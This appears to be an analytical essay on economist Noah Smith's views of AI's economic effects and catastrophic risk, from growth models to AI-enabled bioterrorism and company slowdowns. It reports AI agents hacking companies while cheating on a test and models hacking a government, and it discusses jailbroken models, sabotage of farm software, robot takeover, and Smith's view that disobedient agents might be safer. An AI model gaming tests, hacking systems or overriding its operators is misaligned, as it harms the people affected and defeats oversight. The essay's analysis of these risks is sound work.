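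The argument is that a reasoner, however clever, can extract only the information its data contain, and that in chaotic systems a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

These limits are plausible for elections and lunch, but they don't show that intelligence in general has little more to offer. In many problems in mathematics, programming and engineering, the necessary information is already available and the hard part is finding the answer, so greater intelligence could remain valuable there for a long time. The slow change Smith sees could also mean that companies need years to reorganize around a new technology.

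Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously even if it never reasons much better than people. One reason is that companies can build more machines, while the number of people depends on birth rates. AI could also help firms copy know-how that nobody has written down. Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines, depends on many small techniques spread among its employees. Sensors could record such work in other factories, and AI could suggest improvements and learn from the results.

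The point about building more machines is in tension with his argument about jobs. Smith writes of AI's cognitive work, "It’s not free, but nor is it limited." But his 2024 argument that people would stay employed relied on computing power being limited, and his critics expect rapid growth in that power to push wages down.

### Control without understanding

His most ambitious hope comes from "The Third Magic", an essay he published at the end of 2022 and reposted in 2025. In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, the economist Brad DeLong summarizes the three stages it describes. Writing let people accumulate knowledge, science let them find general laws, and AI lets them predict and control things for which they have no simple law.

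Smith's example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for principles that would let a computer talk like a person and made little progress. Language models then learned to do it from huge amounts of text, though nobody can fully explain how. In the July 2026 post, Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. He suggests that such laws may also govern economies, plasma or turbulence, in which case AI could exploit them there too.

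This is compatible with diminishing returns to human-style reasoning, because the gains would come from handling more data. But those gains would depend on having enough data, a limit Smith describes in the same post. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, whereas data on plasma require expensive experiments, and economists cannot rerun a recession thousands of times. Some subjects may have cloud laws that AI can't learn because nobody can collect enough observations.

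DeLong called the 2022 essay better than almost anything else he had read that year, but he doubts that AI is yet a world-changing advance on the level of writing and science. He advises people to demand a theory or rigorous trials wherever failure would be catastrophic. A theory can indicate when a method should stop working, while engineers without one may learn that conditions have changed only when a prediction fails.

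### Two models of growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) summarizes a different explanation for slow change, from the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In their model, production depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back output even when everything else improves. If a project takes ten hours and AI does nine hours of the work instantly, output can rise tenfold, but no further until someone speeds up the remaining hour. If AI does only half the work, output can at most double. Jones and Tonetti project that output will be about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

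Their bottlenecks would explain why AI can make astonishing progress in mathematics without much change in GDP. This differs from diminishing returns because greater intelligence would still be valuable once people removed the bottlenecks. The robots and factory sensors Smith discusses are ways to remove them.

The essay objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 40 years of data and treat new ideas as equally useful for every task. In practice, companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it cannot show AI speeding up its own development.

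The equation for new ideas shows why this matters:

rate of new ideas = q·Rᵐ·Qⁿ

Q is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, and q is a constant. The exponent m measures how much extra effort helps, and n measures how much past ideas help in finding new ones. Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q·Rᵐ·Qⁿ⁻¹. If n is less than 1 and research effort stays fixed, this growth slows as Q rises, because ideas get harder to find.

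If AI does the research and research effort grows in proportion to Q, the growth rate is proportional to Qᵐ⁺ⁿ⁻¹. If m is 0.5 and n is 0.3, growth still slows. If n is 0.7 instead, each doubling of Q raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling comes sooner. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, this kind of feedback can make growth explode despite bottlenecks.

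Smith's view lies between the two models. In the podcast interview *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he argued that real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to bring 20% annual growth, since people who expect to be far richer have reason to borrow now. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors believe, but investors could be wrong about a feedback process that has barely begun. Today's modest growth doesn't rule out explosive growth later, because the early years in a model with explosive growth can look ordinary.

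Even explosive growth might not raise wages. According to a passage on the blog Outside the Beltway, an English construction worker earned about the same in 1800 as in 1230, after inflation, despite humanity's first surge of growth.

### Who gains from the investment boom?

Companies are spending so much on data centers that the construction affects the economy. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, described AI as a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that had created remarkably few jobs for the money spent. About two-thirds of the cost of a large data center goes to computing equipment, most of it imported. Spending on nonresidential construction had been roughly flat under President Trump.

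Smith (2026) replied five days later, in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, that anyone arguing about jobs should look at employment. Construction employment had risen since late 2022, even as a share of the workforce, despite mass deportations of construction workers. The trades needed for data centers had gained most, and construction workers' real wages had also risen. He argued that Krugman had also overlooked benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers.

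The disagreement depends partly on the starting date. Krugman attributes the construction boom under President Biden largely to clean-energy policy, and that policy probably explains some of the increase since 2022 that Smith credits to AI. But data centers have added to construction spending, even though the total has been flat. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year.

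Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data center buildout. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. With the accompanying stock market boom included, the effects were 0.6% and 0.3 points. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he finds the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves productivity gains out of these estimates.

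In a labor force of roughly 170 million, 0.3 points is about half a million people. In his Labor Day post, Smith quoted a larger figure from The Economist, which estimated that AI had created around a million American jobs, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. But The Economist counted jobs in growing industries and occupations, and many of the electricians and engineers in those jobs would have found work elsewhere. Furman's model accounts for this, and for the higher interest rates that reduce hiring in areas such as housing.

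Smith's evidence refutes the claim that AI does nothing for ordinary Americans, but it doesn't show that they receive much of the gain. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Smith accepts that the long-run effect on income and wealth is unknown and that regular Americans could benefit more. He had worried about extreme inequality himself in April 2026, in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, because one or two firms might make huge profits by selling the best models for programming and cybersecurity.

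A few months earlier, he had nearly the opposite worry. In 2025 he wondered whether the AI industry was in a bubble, and in December whether AI would become vital but barely profitable, like airlines or solar power. By April he thought a bubble looked much less likely, because businesses were paying large sums for AI agents that write software. Strong sales do reduce that risk, but investors can still lose money if they overpay for a useful technology or build more capacity than customers need.

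Furman's model implies that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower the year after. That is far from a recession. Some of the jobs that Smith credits to AI would be lost, even though AI had not replaced the workers.

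## How his reasoning about AI catastrophe changed

Nobody has data on an AI catastrophe, so Smith reasons about it from imagined scenarios and comparisons with history. His views changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, mainly because AI systems learned to do things he had not expected.

### 2023: chatbots only talk

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Smith answered people who took ChatGPT as a sign that AI would soon destroy humanity, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Smith accepted that AGI might do so one day, but argued that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, only produced text, and only when someone asked for it. He wrote that people assume a good talker has all the other abilities of a human mind, just as they assume a hand at the end of a sleeve has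 an arm attached.

He listed ways humanity could die quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and killer robots, and looked for a way a language model could cause each. He reasoned that nobody sensible would let a chatbot decide whether to launch missiles, and that robots did not run on text. A chatbot might tell terrorists how to make a weapon, but it could only repeat what was already in books or on the web, so it added little to a search engine. It might try to talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already did that. A rogue chatbot would also probably talk people into something less serious first, which would put everyone on guard.

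Commenters replied that people in AI safety feared what the research behind the chatbots of 2023 would lead to, and that hardly any of them feared the chatbots themselves. Smith's argument depended on limits that engineers were already working to remove, so even if it was right about ChatGPT, it might not be reassuring for long.

His comparison with search engines was weak even then. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio points out that someone searching for scattered information will probably miss some of it, while a language model can put it together in answer to a single question.

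### December 2025: would a superintelligence be peaceful?

Smith turned to superintelligence in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025). He said people guessing what it would do were like ants five million years ago guessing what humans would do to their anthills. He could not rule out that it would kill everyone. But he rejected Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's conclusion that nobody should ever build one, because similar fears could have kept people from taking up agriculture. The comparison with agriculture understates the problem. If farming had failed in one valley, people elsewhere could have gone on hunting, but human extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

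He also argued that a superintelligence would probably coexist peacefully with people. He restated the argument two months later, saying that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that cooperation works better in the long run than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expected the same of smarter AI.

Evidence that clever people and rich societies are peaceful does not easily apply to AI. Humans mostly feel some sympathy for one another and live under laws that punish violence. Intelligence helps them get what they want, but it does not explain why they want peace. An AI could be far more intelligent than people without sharing their sympathy or fearing their laws.

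Smith supplies counterexamples himself. He compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, and the settlers came from the more technologically advanced societies. He has also said that industrial technology led to wars that killed tens of millions before countries learned more restraint.

His economics does not settle the matter either, because a superintelligence might gain more by taking people's land and energy than by trading with them, even if trade would benefit both sides. Newman's imagined ruler might similarly prefer chip factories to human workers. Peaceful coexistence is possible, but Smith's argument gives little reason to put the risk of extinction as low as 0.1%, his estimate that month.

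### February 2026: losing control and being killed

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 13, 2026), Smith described how his pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, and wrote that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets they can overpower, he wrote, but they had never needed to apply that principle to intelligence. Now AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and carry out ever longer programming tasks alone. He wrote that living alongside it would be like sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of one's life. By July he was writing that AGI had already arrived.

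Readers asked why he had become so gloomy. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published later in February, he separated two questions that the tiger post had treated as one. One was whether people would lose control of their future, which he had always expected. The gloomy tone came partly from his bad mood over his sick rabbit.

Smith had grown up reading Vernor Vinge, Charles Stross, Arthur C. Clarke and Iain M. Banks, and it seemed impossible to him that humans were the most intelligent beings possible. In Banks's Culture novels, AIs run civilization and protect people who have little useful left to do. Smith finds that future wistful and a little sad, but not terrifying. He likens it to a much kinder version of how the United States treats Native Americans today.

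That comparison should worry him more than it does. Any kindness came after conquest and mass death, and people would need a way to get the protection without being conquered first. Banks's fiction can make a gentle loss of control easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that real AI would be kind, because Banks chose to write kind machines.

Smith had also changed his mind about whether AI might kill people. He thought his 2023 argument still held for chatbots, but that he had been wrong to apply it to language models in general. Computer code is a language too, and an easier one to learn, because a computer can check whether a program works. Language models had become agents, programs that write and run code and keep going until they finish a task. Smith had not foreseen "vibe coding", in which a person describes some software and an AI writes it.

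He considered three ways AI could cause a disaster. The least urgent was a robot takeover, in which an AI that controlled mines, chip factories and robot factories could reproduce without people. This was a more violent version of his 2024 worry that AI might own its means of production. But robots were still crude and AI lacked long-term memory, so he thought there was time to prepare.

A failure of farm software worried him somewhat more. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software that AI will soon write. If an AI sabotaged that software, people could begin to starve within weeks, and too few human programmers might be left to repair it. Smith cited an Anthropic experiment in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about code they had just written. He was embarrassed to have missed this scenario in 2023, because E. M. Forster had described something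 like it in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops".

Smith's main reassurance was that no company has a monopoly on AI, so farmers could use a different AI to fix what the first had broken. That would help if one system went wrong, but less so if the attacker had locked people out of the machines or the other AIs refused to cooperate. Smith acknowledged both possibilities.

Bioterrorism was at the top of his list. He imagined someone removing an AI's safeguards (jailbreaking it) and ordering it to design deadly, contagious viruses and have automated laboratories make them. He cited a test of laboratory problem-solving on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise.

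Smith, who admitted he was not a biologist, asked GPT-5.2 about the scenario. According to its answer, new viruses still had to be tested in a laboratory, even with AI, but a single pathogen could be catastrophic if it was dangerous enough. Smith doubted that every laboratory would keep people involved once full automation was cheaper. The same economic pressure was taking people out of programming.

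### The genie and the god

Soon afterward, Smith returned to Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's podcast about AI extinction risk. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), Smith put the chance that AI would cause civilization to collapse at about 10%. The 0.1% he had given in December was for human extinction. He said he might then have put civilizational collapse at 1%, which would make the increase about tenfold.

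Smith explained the change by comparing AI to a god and a genie. A superintelligence with its own goals would be like a god, and he still thought it had little reason to kill anyone. Before that, AI would be like a genie that could do enormous things and would do whatever its owner asked. He had expected powerful agents to develop their own purposes, or to go wrong early enough to alert people. Instead, they kept carrying out people's instructions for longer and longer periods. He considered a genie more dangerous than a god because some people want to do terrible things.

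He therefore feels safer when AI agents misbehave. An agent that doesn't always obey might refuse a murderous order, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to treat a false alarm as an American attack. Misbehavior also warns society while the damage is small. The second reason is better, because Petrov used good judgment, while an agent that wanders off task may ignore a harmless order and carry out a terrible one.

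The 10% figure has a shaky basis. Smith questioned several AI models, whose initial estimates were about 1.5%, and raised further considerations until their estimates reached 10%. Chatbots' answers often shift under repeated pressure, and he pushed only for higher numbers. He also looked at a 2023 survey in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right. Acting on the higher figure is reasonable as a precaution, but that doesn't make 10% the best estimate.

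Shapira, whose own estimate was about 50%, asked why Smith's worst case was only a virus that a person had ordered, if AI could become godlike. Smith answered that new technologies tend to do the most harm early on. Countries built enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilization, then reduced their stockpiles, and industrial countries poisoned their rivers before cleaning them up. Shapira doubted that AI would follow these patterns. Smith conceded that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened, but thought history was still a better guide than thought experiments about superintelligence.

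In each of his examples, though, people stayed in charge and could correct their mistakes. They could do the same with a genie, if they survived its early misuse. The point of Shapira's challenge was that they might not get the chance with a god.

Shapira also asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for predicting agents. Smith said no, and argued that Yudkowsky's followers had made the danger worse. He said that governments act only on threats that resemble something they have already seen, so anyone who wants to restrict superintelligence should start by warning about bioterrorism. Officials in Washington kept asking him whether he was "with the Yudkowsky people".

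Events that September partly supported his view. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing toward a superintelligence that could kill everyone. As Smith recounted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the warning spread to national television, and politicians began calling for regulation. He had said that this very message could not work. But it came soon after AI agents had hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that attack as a reason to slow down. Perhaps people needed to see a smaller disaster before they would listen to the warning.

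### How hard would an attack be?

Smith set out his fear most fully on August 28, 2026, in *Here’s how we’re all going to die*. In the story that opens the post, an angry teenager in 2029 finds a jailbroken Chinese language model and tells it to destroy humanity. The model designs 100 viruses, five of which work. They spread widely before anyone becomes ill, so vaccines arrive too late. The AI does only what the teenager asks and has no goal of its own to harm anyone. Smith gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of ending civilization and about a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing" destruction.

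He did not break the 10% down. An attack of this kind requires a capable model without safeguards, someone determined to use it, a virus that works as intended, a way to produce it, and a failed response. If these five conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 63% for a single attempt to have a 10% chance of success. Many people could try over many years, which raises the overall risk, but only if such a virus is biologically possible.

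Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on computers, thinks AI-engineered superviruses are not going to kill us all, at least for a few decades. The blog post *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes his reply to Smith at length. Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between lethality and ease of spread, that nobody has done the basic science needed to escape it, and that an AI could not work out how without long and expensive experiments. He considers Covid close to the worst that a pandemic virus can do, because many people had cases mild enough to ignore and so passed it on.

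A trade-off seen in natural viruses may not apply to designed ones. Smith's imagined viruses also kill only after they have spread, so the trade-off might constrain them less. But Wilke's point about experiments is strong, because Smith's story needs five untested designs to succeed. It also agrees with Smith's own point in July that AI can extract only the information its data contain.

Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, takes a position between the two. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he writes that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but cannot invent a new one from nothing. An attacker also still needs materials and services from the biology supply chain. But the work now takes fewer experiments. In the related task of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, about one design in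 a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once required a large one.

In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange likewise expects AI to give its biggest boost to skilled people who have not yet reached the limit of what is possible. On that view, Smith should have focused on trained scientists and government weapons programs, which would gain more from AI than an angry teenager would. There are far fewer of them than angry teenagers, but they are much more likely to succeed.

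Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* similarly concludes that AI does not yet much change the calculation for someone who wants to cause harm, partly because it also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier. Robots and automated laboratories could change that by reducing the skill an attacker needs. Smith's scenario therefore depends on laboratories as well as AI models, and his worry about automation is better founded than his view of what a beginner could do.

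### Slowing AI down

Smith told Shapira that a 10% risk justified drastic action, but that he didn't know whether a pause in AI development was the right action. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. In *Roundup #89* on October 1, Smith discussed a game-theory model of when companies would slow down together without government intervention.

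In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. If that risk is low, both race, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

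A company with a clear lead can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Smith thought he could almost see this happening when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public and OpenAI paused development after some of its models hacked the government. If companies are level, they all have to hold back, and each needs to know that the others aren't secretly racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

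Smith liked the result that a high enough risk makes slowing down the only rational choice. He cautioned that game theory had given unreliable advice in the Cold War, when small changes in assumptions could reverse the best strategy. He also doubted that safety research was advancing steadily. The model shows why that matters. If two companies are level with each other and with safety, holding back together pays at least as well as racing when:

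yearly risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow if both race. If that rate is 10% a year and safety advances at 40% of top speed, restraint is the better choice when the risk is at least 6% a year. If safety advances at only 10% of top speed, the risk has to reach 9%. Companies are therefore less willing to wait for safety research when it is slow.

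Smith's estimate of a 10% chance of collapse, spread over 20 years, is about 0.5% a year. At that risk, both companies in this example would earn more by racing, because they count only their own lost profits and not the lives other people could lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also took harm to society into account. At the risk Smith estimates, the model supports government action more than trust in voluntary restraint.

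It also fits his bioterrorism scenario imperfectly, because it assumes that danger comes from the most advanced AI, while Smith's teenager uses a Chinese model that is some way behind. An American slowdown would not stop Chinese companies from releasing such a model. In the subtitle of his September post, Smith wrote that both skeptics and China need to be "properly scared". A Chinese government that feared AI-enabled bioterrorism would have its own reasons to restrict dangerous models, whatever it thought of American intentions.

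Smith has also supported export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips. The two positions can be compatible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, and controls could help preserve a lead that lets the country in front slow down. But in their model of restraint, the country behind keeps racing until it catches up, so controls give the leader more time without producing an agreement. They could also make an agreement harder to reach if China sees American talk of safety as another way to hold it back. In November, the American government proposed tighter limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, asked whether Beijing would retaliate.

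### December 2026: building defenses

In the introduction to *AI biosecurity*, a conversation with the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam published on December 4, 2026, Smith called AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity. AI can help defenders design vaccines, detect outbreaks and clean indoor air. But he argued that society also has to prevent people from creating biological weapons, because doctors can't change the human body nearly as thoroughly as programmers can repair software.

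Smith answered skeptical biologists by pointing out how often experts underestimate AI. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it did so within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Their median answer was 2030, but AI had reached that level by April 2025. OpenAI had also just reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose models designed without help from specialized biology software.

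Smith acknowledges that biology differs from mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but only experiments can show what a virus does in a living body. A troubleshooting test also measures knowledge more than the ability to make anything. The forecasting errors are good evidence that expertise will become easier to get, but weaker evidence about production, where Kaelber sees the remaining obstacles.

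Smith's advice on planning doesn't depend on his 10% estimate. Because defenses take years to build, he thinks governments should prepare for the AI that will exist when the defenses are finished. Many of his critics want similar defenses for other reasons. Wilke recommends disease surveillance, faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air against natural outbreaks, and Kaelber would prepare first for viruses that scientists already know. The disagreement about the odds matters more for measures with large drawbacks, such as slowing AI development. Kaelber expects a slowdown to help less against biological threats than against cyberattacks.
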